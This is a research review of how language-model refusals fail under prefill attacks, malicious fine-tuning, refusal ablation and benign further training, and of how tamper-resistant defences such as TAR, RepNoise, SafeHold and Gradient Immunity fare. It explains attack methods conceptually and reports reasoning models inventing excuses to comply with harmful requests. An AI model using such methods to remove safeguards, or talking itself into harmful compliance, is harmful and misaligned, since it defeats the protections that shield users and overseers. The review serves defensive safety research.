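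The Qwen-3 results are also relevant to models that reason in writing about a request. Before the extra training, reasoning about safety usually did not prevent a harmful answer once the model had begun to comply. Of 384 answers, 145 contained explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were harmful, and the reasoning typically came after the harmful content. After the extra training, 231 answers contained such reasoning and 196 of those were safe, so it accompanied many of the retrained model's recoveries.

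### Supplied openings on newer models

Newer open-weight models generally still have this weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models from six providers and obtained harmful answers from all of them. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

The researchers also put each of 179 harmful requests to a model 115 times without an opening, to separate the effect of the openings from that of repeated attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so supplied openings were only part of its weakness. Other models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, resisted repeated direct requests much better. With the same number of attempts and a range of supplied openings, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly all of the large recent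 models. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%.

High success rates alone do not show that safety training affected only the first few tokens of these models' answers. A supplied opening skips the point where the model would normally refuse, but it also adds text that may change how the model interprets the rest of the task. In the two-hypothesis model of in-context learning, for example, a compliant opening would count as evidence that the assistant complies. Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump from 0.3% to 99.4% could be due to shallow training, to the opening acting as strong evidence of compliance, or to both. Comparing Kimi's predictions token by token with those of its base model would help show how much each contributes.

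### Hosted and downloaded models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop users from writing any part of the answer. An OpenAI engineer told a developer that "we have no plans to allow pre-fill", according to Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro. Other providers have allowed pre-fill. DeepSeek's official API accepted openings supplied by users, and Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine used it for all their attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

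Blocking supplied openings would not have been enough to protect that model. The researchers spent about 150 minutes preparing their opening, and it succeeded on 99.6% of requests. A published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model took about 15 minutes to apply, used only the user's prompt, and succeeded on every request. A prompt can also make a compliant opening more likely without supplying it, as the suffix attacks on Llama 2 did.

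Hosted models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks in general. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a FAR.AI comparison of four leading models, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. Near-total failure under attack is therefore not inevitable for a capable model. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because hosted models can also have filters that check requests and answers.

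Someone who downloads a model controls its whole answer, including the first words, and can switch off any filters that came with it. Any resistance to supplied openings then has to come from the weights. A developer who discovers a weakness after release can train the next version to recover from harmful openings, but cannot repair copies already downloaded.

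## Malicious fine-tuning of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can maliciously fine-tune it, which means training it further on harmful examples to undo its refusals. A few dozen examples can be enough to overcome ordinary safety training. Researchers have tried to build defences into the weights before release, so that this training either fails or ruins the model. Most of these defences failed when other teams trained for longer or changed small details of the attack. Two methods published in 2026 did much better in their developers' tests, but an attacker who holds all of the weights could disable either one.

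### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. They estimated dangerous ability as a product:

dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model tries to answer. The team wrote 1,111 such requests with the help of another model.

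Two methods removed the safeguards. The first was fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The second was refusal ablation, which edits the weights to erase an internal signal associated with refusal and needs no training.

On biology, most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The safety gap grows with size because larger models have more knowledge, which the safeguards did not remove. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

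These figures may understate how fast the gap grows, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy on four-option questions, and accuracy above that level doubles from 30 points to 60. But the product combines results from two sets of questions, so it overstates dangerous ability if models are worse at harmful questions than at harmless ones. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Refusal ablation had little effect on quality.

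A developer who tests only the released version would miss this growth, because dangerous ability stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models with safeguards in place, whatever their size.

### The defender moves first

The developer of an open-weight model commits to a defence once, before release. The attacker can then study the weights and choose the data, method and length of training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that the developer can't win by training for longer, because the attacker sets the training budget afterwards. They cite a rule from older research on adversarial attacks that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

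Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that attackers will not use a significant fraction of the computation needed for pretraining, because anyone with that much could train an unsafeguarded model instead. A defence that withstood attacks up to this limit would come close to removing the harmful behaviour, but tests so far have used far less computation.

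A defence with a lower limit can still be useful if its developers state the limit. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare a stated limit to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### How TAR and RepNoise work

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed, prepares a model for attacks by simulating them. They mainly used it to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unable to answer questions about hazardous subjects. They began by training the model to turn hazardous text into random internal activations, which cut its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP almost to the level of guessing. This step alone gave little protection, because fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 62% on average. They then repeated three steps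 750 times:

- Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
- At several points along this simulated attack, measure how uncertain the copy still is about hazardous text.
- Adjust the original weights so that an attacked copy would stay more uncertain, while preserving performance on harmless text.

In words, the quantity that training minimises (the loss) is

loss = a × (certainty about hazardous text after a simulated attack) + b × (error on harmless text)

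The weights a and b set the balance between resistance and usefulness. An earlier approach raised the attacker's prediction error instead of the model's uncertainty. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell quickly. Maximising uncertainty kept the error high throughout.

In the first version of the paper, the team tested 28 attacks and claimed that TAR resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps. Across 26 attacks, the TAR model's average accuracy on the biology questions was 35%, compared with 71% for the undefended model and 61% to 66% for four other defences. But TAR also reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 67% to 55%. A version of TAR for refusing harmful requests did less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against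 it 64% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

Longer simulated attacks protected the model for longer. As Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulation from 8 steps to 64, the real attacker's prediction error stayed high for more steps before it fell. The developer can therefore use more computation to delay an attacker further, but the attacker can respond by training for longer.

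In 2024, Rosati and colleagues published Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model to push its internal activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer. The method aims to delete the information an attacker would need, and does not simulate an attack. Rosati and colleagues reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but that a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, could break the defence.

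### Small changes that broke both defences

Qi and colleagues repeated these attacks on the developers' released models. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings but shuffled the training examples, which the original code did not do. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

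TAR was also sensitive to the random seed. In the original tests, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. With five seeds per attack, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were reproducible but unrepresentative.

An attacker can do several fine-tuning runs and keep the best one, just as they can repeat jailbreak attempts, so the average result across runs is a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker.

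Changes to the software and the training schedule made the attacks more reliable. With a widely used training program instead of the original code, fine-tuning made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the TAR model became unstable in the first few steps, with very large updates that probably damaged the model. When they used a schedule that started more gradually and slowed down later, training was smooth and consistently restored most of the lost accuracy. TAR's resistance may therefore have come largely from an instability that a careful attacker can avoid.

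Averaging over attacks also hid a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had measured themselves. TAR largely failed against low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, but only 2 of the 28 original attacks used it. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25%, the level of random guessing, and two raised it to 70%, the average would be only 28%, even though an attacker who picked the right method would get 70%.

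Models treated with TAR or RepNoise still contained much of the information these methods were supposed to delete. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard test, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Fine-tuning the models on data that didn't include the forbidden information also restored much of it.

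Tamirisa and colleagues replied in their revised paper that the chat-format weakness came from hazardous material accidentally included in their data of harmless examples. The weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained. Qi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the new model refused harmless biology questions too readily. Tamirisa and colleagues also found an error in the software that shuffled the data, which had made the data orders used in testing a subset of those used in training. After they corrected it, resistance to one attack held for 500 steps in all five runs but varied widely by 1,000 steps, so the defence did delay this attack, but only briefly.

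### Two strategies and four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues looked for a common weakness in 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025. They sorted the defences into two strategies. Anchoring tries to stop harmful training from working. Self-destruction lets the model learn harmful behaviour but tries to make its general ability collapse as it does, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

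They also found four templates for the loss. Each builds on a standard alignment loss, which is the model's error in refusing harmful requests plus its error on ordinary tasks.

| Template | What training minimises | What limits the protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The highest alignment loss that any small change to the model could cause, plus weighted error on ordinary tasks | The size of change considered | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
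| Information removal | Alignment loss, minus weighted error on harmful answers, plus a penalty for useful structure in the activations on harmful inputs | The activations present when the developer trains the defence | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | Alignment loss, plus a weighted penalty on the model after a simulated attack | The length and type of the simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | Alignment loss, plus a term that makes progress on harmful data damage ordinary performance | The link between harmful and ordinary behaviour | SDD, SEAM |

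Look-ahead training can be used for either anchoring or self-destruction. TAR uses it for anchoring, so that the model should still lack harmful knowledge after an attack. CTRAP uses it for self-destruction. It simulates one harmful training step, then trains the model so that after such a step it would answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. SDD gets a similar effect without a simulation by training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Undoing this behaviour should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

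The templates overlap, and the paper puts one defence, AntiDote, under different templates in its table and its main text. The argument built on the templates also does not prove that the defences fail. Each defence is designed for a limited attack, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public, but a defence may still hold beyond the attack it was designed for. TAR, for example, simulated attacks of 64 steps but held for about 500. Longer attacks are needed to test how far such protection extends.

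### Seventy-two runs of longer training

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β, then attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They attacked the four undefended models in the same way for comparison.

Each attack used LoRA to train on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. It went through the data three times, in 3,375 steps of eight examples each. The researchers saved the model at 21 checkpoints and tested each one on 1,000 new harmful requests. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The researchers also measured capability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests.

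In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. The average increase was 0.372, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences had almost no effect on how harmful the model was by the end of training.

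The outcome varied more on other models. The table gives four examples, all at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

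Malicious fine-tuning made Llama-2 harmful despite the Vaccine defence, and left it more capable than at release. Zephyr defended with CTRAP lost only about 7 points of capability under attack, although CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse. When Qwen3 defended with VAA was attacked, its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while its capability dropped to roughly the level of guessing on four-option questions.

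VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, with harmfulness never above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, a loss of more than a third of its accuracy. That loss may also explain part of the low harmfulness, since a less capable model writes less useful answers to harmful requests.

### How much delay the curves show

The count of 72 out of 72 includes increases in harmfulness as small as 0.022 and doesn't show when harmfulness rose. Measuring the delay requires comparing the defended model's curve with the undefended model's under the same attack.

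In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On these curves, many of the defences hardly delayed the rise, although Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defences "delay malicious fine-tuning rather than prevent it". On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, these defences also did not change the final level of harm.

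The plots can make the defences look stronger or weaker than they are. Both defended and undefended curves stay flat at first, partly because the attack's learning rate climbs from zero over the first 337 steps. This period includes 15 of the 21 checkpoints and takes up about 70% of the logarithmic axis. An attacker with a shorter schedule might need far fewer steps than the curves suggest. A defence that doubled the steps needed would move the curve by less than a tenth of the axis's width, which is easy to overlook. Each later checkpoint is also about 1.5 times as far into training as the one before it, so the experiment could miss a smaller delay altogether.

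Each run used a single random seed. This matters more for the exceptions than for the overall pattern, because Qi and colleagues found that changing the seed alone could break TAR and RepNoise. VAA on Zephyr might fail with another seed, a different dataset or more training. Three passes through 9,000 examples is also a limited amount of training, and the researchers varied how long the attacker trained but not the number of different examples.

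The tests also left out nine of the 15 defences, including TAR and every method based on removing information. The researchers had to adapt SAM-unlearning, originally a way to delete knowledge of biology, to harmful requests in general, so its results may not reflect the original method. They also used the same 600 questions to choose the settings of four defences and to measure capability afterwards, which could inflate those defences' capability scores.

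### SafeHold and training that the provider controls

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeHold, a defence for companies that fine-tune their own models on customers' data. Customers may send harmful examples, but the company runs the training and can add its own objectives to every step. In tests of SafeHold, harmful behaviour became rarer as malicious fine-tuning continued.

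SafeHold adds two terms to the usual loss:

loss = error on the customer's data + 0.6 × (change in the first word of answers) + 1.0 × (error in producing a full refusal)

The company computes both added terms on eight fixed harmful requests. The first term keeps the model's predictions for the start of an answer close to those of the original model. The second trains the model to complete a standard refusal. Both are needed because a model can start to refuse and then comply. One fine-tuned model had an initial refusal probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on 68 requests, but gave harmful content for 52 of them.

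Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models that can write code on 300 harmful examples, for 600 steps of one example each. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 95% of requests for malicious code and similar help, averaged over three test sets. With the SafeHold defence, they succeeded on 23%, compared with 47% for the best of five other defences. The success rate with SafeHold was 36% after 300 steps and lower after 600. Average scores on a test of ordinary programming rose from 42% in the original models to 48%.

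SafeHold avoids the defender's usual disadvantage because it acts at every training step, so longer training also gives the model more practice at refusing. This advantage disappears when the attacker runs the training, because anyone with the weights can leave out both added terms and train on the harmful data alone. The researchers produced their undefended models this way, with a 95% success rate. Tian and colleagues state explicitly that the method requires the provider to control the training.

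The test was also short. It trained each model on 600 examples, counting repeats, compared with 27,000 in the runs by Zloczower and colleagues. The short length matters less for a hosted service, because the company can also limit how much a customer trains.

The undefended models from these experiments give another reason to doubt that malicious fine-tuning teaches much that is new. Simple classifiers that Tian and colleagues trained on the internal activations of three of these models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly after the attack. The models kept the information needed to recognise harmful requests but no longer refused them.

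### Gradient Immunity and a layer that must stay in place

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, tried to build lasting protection into the released model itself. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the model's layers. Their method inserts a fixed layer after the last ordinary one to block this signal for harmful examples, so the earlier layers learn nothing from them.

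The layer recognises harmful examples by their internal activations. From a set of known harmful examples, the developer computes a matrix W that turns their activations h into something close to zero. During training, the layer computes

r = (size of hW) / (size of h)

If r is below a threshold, it blocks the gradient. In normal use, a second component reverses the layer's effect on the activations, so the model answers as it did before.

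With the defence in place, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples left attack success unchanged in all six tests. On one set of requests, success against Llama stayed at 1% with the defence but rose from 1% to 74% without it. On the hardest dataset, however, the defence's threshold also blocked 21% of harmless training examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, which would hinder legitimate users.

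These results provide little evidence about how the defence would perform against an attacker with new data. In two of the three datasets, the same 100 harmful examples were used to build the defence and to attack it. In the third, the developers had set the threshold on examples that covered the attack data. If the layer blocks every example in the attack, the model has nothing to learn from, so attack success is almost guaranteed to stay the same. When some unfamiliar harmful examples got past the threshold, the protection usually survived small updates, but large ones could break it.

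Huang and colleagues also rule out attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected layer. They study models in which most weights are open but the provider protects a small part, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. They discuss how such protection might work in theory, but their experiments assume that it holds. With fully open weights, an attacker could remove both added components. This should not make the model less capable, because the components together leave its normal answers unchanged.

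Neither method therefore contradicts what Zloczower and colleagues found for attackers with full control. SafeHold could protect a hosted fine-tuning service, and Gradient Immunity might make some partly protected releases harder to misuse if the provider can keep the layer in place.

A defence that withstood any amount of harmful training would still leave other ways to tamper with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activations instead, with far fewer resources. The refusal ablation that Dombrowski and colleagues tested also involves no training and, unlike fine-tuning, barely reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

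## Further training without harmful intent

Companies and researchers often train a finished model further to adapt it to a task, improve its reasoning or make it more helpful. This can weaken its refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Across experiments, the share of the original safety training that survived ranged from less than half to nearly all.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers trained both models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmless data weakened both models' refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. The researchers suggested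 that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the direction in which training changes behaviour matters more than whether the data are harmful. If a model tends to refuse a request, training it on an example that answers the request pushes it towards compliance. Malicious fine-tuning does this with harmful requests, but harmless requests that trigger refusals might have a similar effect.

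To test this, they inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions and kept the original harmless answers. They recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the altered instructions before training. After 300 training steps, they measured the attack success rate on harmful requests from AdvBench, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Position of keywords | One keyword: refused before | One keyword: attack success after | Four keywords: refused before | Four keywords: attack success after |
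|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of instruction | 100% | 13% | 100% | 17% |
| End of instruction | 72% | 9% | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered | 33% | 11% | 91% | 69% |

Four keywords triggered about as many refusals when placed at the end of an instruction as when scattered through it, but attack success was 14 times as high with the scattered keywords. According to Wang and colleagues, a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed position without becoming less likely to refuse anything else. It can't learn to ignore a single scattered keyword this way, but one keyword triggers few refusals, so training has few to remove. Each figure comes from one run.

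To build their main dataset, SafeOff, they rewrote whole instructions to make a refusal more likely and again kept the harmless answers. Llama Guard, a content filter, flagged none of the examples. The table shows average harmfulness on AdvBench after training, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
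| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SafeOff | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Further training on ordinary instructions had almost no effect on safety. SafeOff had a large effect, though smaller than the attack success rate suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B that rate reached 94%, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.82, so many of the answers were not very harmful.

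These results show that data can pass a content filter and still weaken refusals. The evidence that direction is the cause is less complete. In one experiment, the researchers wrote four versions of the same 100 instructions and paired them with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. But the wording of the instructions changed along with the refusal rate.

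A more direct test paired the SafeOff instructions with refusals instead of answers. Attack success fell to zero, but the model also refused all harmless requests in one version of the test and 66.5% in another. Wang and colleagues call this control unresolved, because a model that refuses indiscriminately would pass any safety test. Across all the weights they examined, the changes from SafeOff had a cosine similarity of 0.14 to the changes from a harmful dataset, only slightly higher than the 0.11 for ordinary instructions.

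Few ordinary datasets would accidentally contain enough of these examples to matter. When SafeOff examples made up half of a 1,000-example dataset, attack success on Llama-3.2-3B was 15%. It rose to 30% when they made up 70%, and to 94% when they made up the whole dataset. But the share is not the only factor. When 1,000 SafeOff examples were mixed with 2,000 school mathematics problems, attack success was still 56%, and with 2,000 chat summaries it was 96%. A developer who deliberately trains a model to stop refusing harmless requests may face a greater risk, because that training needs many such examples.

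### Reasoning training

Much larger losses appeared in models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before training on mathematics, science or code, and to 60% to 95% afterwards. They had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and their developers had used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The threshold for harmfulness was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of the answers may have been only mildly harmful.

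In about 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the written reasoning included an unfounded excuse for complying, such as assuming that the user was a security professional. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The training data they could inspect for one model contained none of the usual phrases from these excuses.

The models had not lost the ability to recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they also identified the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When asked directly, they labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. The second result is weak evidence because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives broader support, reporting that a simple classifier could still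 detect harmfulness from the internal activations of all 138 fine-tuned models examined.

Like malicious fine-tuning, further training therefore seems mainly to weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a refusal-producing mechanism near the model's output. If the rest of the model still recognises harm, a little training could restore the link.

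Yong and Bach tested the role of the excuses in 102 cases from a 7-billion-parameter model. Each excuse shifted the model's activations towards compliance and lowered an internal measure of how harmful the request seemed. Both shifts almost disappeared when they made the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse. Artificially raising the measure after an excuse brought back refusals.

Yong and Bach repeated the model's original reasoning training, which had used 1,000 examples, and added 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and performed as well as before in mathematics and science. But about 37% of its safe answers still included an excuse in the reasoning. The added examples stopped most excuses from leading to harm, but the model still tended to produce them.

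### Similarity and the amount of safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether refusals last longer when the original safety data differ from the later training data. They safety-trained Llama 2 base models on up to about 7,700 harmful requests with safe answers. For some models they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later data, and for others the least similar, measuring similarity by a model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the models on 52,000 Alpaca instructions or on SAMSum, which contains 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

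Models whose safety data were less similar to the later training data usually gave fewer harmful answers afterwards. The largest difference after training on harmless data was 10.33 percentage points. For example, after SAMSum training, a 13-billion-parameter model answered 80.33% of harmful requests if its safety data were similar and 70.00% if they were not. But before the later training, high-similarity models of that size already averaged 16.67% and low-similarity ones 10.33%, so much of the gap may have existed from the start. The gap was also 10.33 points between 7-billion-parameter models that started almost equal and were then trained on Alpaca with some safety examples included.

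The amount of safety data had a larger effect than similarity. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model answered. The middle rows give the results for randomly chosen subsets.

| Safety examples | Before further training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
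| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Mixing safety examples into the later training also reduced the harmful share. When Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples equal to 3% of the task data, the share for the model in the last row fell to 21.7% after training on Alpaca and 2.7% after training on SAMSum.

These losses are far larger than those Wang and colleagues found with ordinary data. Wang's team used LoRA to train finished models from Meta and Alibaba on only 1,000 examples. Hsiung and colleagues used at least 16 times as many examples, and their models' only safety training was supervised fine-tuning. Either difference could explain the gap, but neither team tested them separately.

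### Preference data that reward compliance

A dataset meant to make a model more helpful can also contain unnoticed examples that teach harmful behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo models. They compared the internal features activated by preferred and rejected answers in Dolci's preference data, and found examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests.

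They then trained four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on these preferences with DPO. The models complied with harmful requests more often than they had after supervised fine-tuning, and refused fewer harmless ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that DPO had a similar effect on Tulu 3.

The method does not necessarily have this effect. Bhalla and colleagues changed the training reward to favour refusing harmful requests. This raised the refusal rate fairly consistently across the four models and kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. Filtering out the problematic examples worked less consistently.

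### Safety training that survived

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that later training for helpfulness did little damage to safety. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts as an agent with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but gives no dose. A safe agent asks for the dose instead of guessing. Most requests are legitimate, so safety mainly means avoiding harmful actions rather than refusing requests.

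Plaut started with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. All of them scored poorly on safety despite their developers' safety training, so he first trained them on safety himself, using DPO. He then trained them on helpfulness, again with DPO, and tested them on tasks he had kept out of the training. He also trained separate copies on helpfulness alone, and defined

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

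Persistence is 0 if helpfulness training erased the whole safety gain and 1 if it erased none. If safety scores were 2.5 after safety training, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both, persistence would be 0.84.

| Model | Persistence, looser limit on change | Persistence, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
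| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 |

DPO limits how much a model can change at each stage, which could have helped preserve safety in the second stage. But Plaut points out that the first stage had the same limit and still changed the models much more.

When Plaut reversed the order, training for helpfulness first and safety second, the safety training erased almost all of the gain in helpfulness, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04. This result and the one from the original order would both follow if the helpfulness training were weaker than the safety training. The original models already scored between 2.17 and 2.69 out of 3 for helpfulness with one of the two evaluators, so the helpfulness training may have had little to improve. Plaut doubts that this training was ineffective but could not rule this out. He also tested only one benchmark and one training method,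 on models well behind the state of the art.

Persistence, calculated with the same formula but using harmful answers in place of safety scores, was lower in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. The 7-billion-parameter model with the most safety data had a persistence of 0.44 after Alpaca and 0.50 after SAMSum. The figures were 0.29 and 0.39 with 5,000 safety examples, and about −0.03 and 0.21 with 1,000. Plaut's high average therefore does not hold for refusals in general, although the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the difference.

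### The elasticity hypothesis

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used much more data than alignment training. They call this elasticity, and define a model as elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its original state using far less data than the alignment training did.

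Their theorem treats a language model as a data compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. It considers a large dataset 1 (pretraining), a smaller dataset 2 (safety training) and a very small dataset 3 (further training). Let γ1 and γ2 measure how poorly the model compresses the first two. Let k be the size of dataset 1 divided by that of dataset 2, and l the size of dataset 3 divided by that of dataset 2. When k is very large and l very small,

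dγ2/dl = Θ(k × dγ1/dl)

Both rates of change are positive, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors. As the amount of further training increases, the model's fit to the safety data worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. If the pretraining data were a million times larger, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further.

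The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model compresses all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its original state is easier than moving it forward. They saved versions of three Llama models at several points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the training text is, and the two directions used different text, so a lower loss does not prove that the model moved more easily.

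The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more safety training loses its safety faster when later trained on unsafe examples. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The same happened when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe examples. In further tests, the initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

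A model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on positive film reviews and then reversed the training until their behaviour matched the base model's. The models still assigned a higher probability to the positive reviews than the base model did, and those with more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain these lasting effects.

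Plaut's results also count against a broad version of the hypothesis, in which any further training quickly undoes safety training. His safety and helpfulness stages were both tiny compared with pretraining, so the size of the pretraining data is no reason to expect the effects of one to last and those of the other to disappear. His results do not refute the theorem, which concerns compression rather than the safety of an agent's actions. The rebound experiments also used data that directly opposed the earlier training, while Plaut's helpfulness data did not always conflict with safety.

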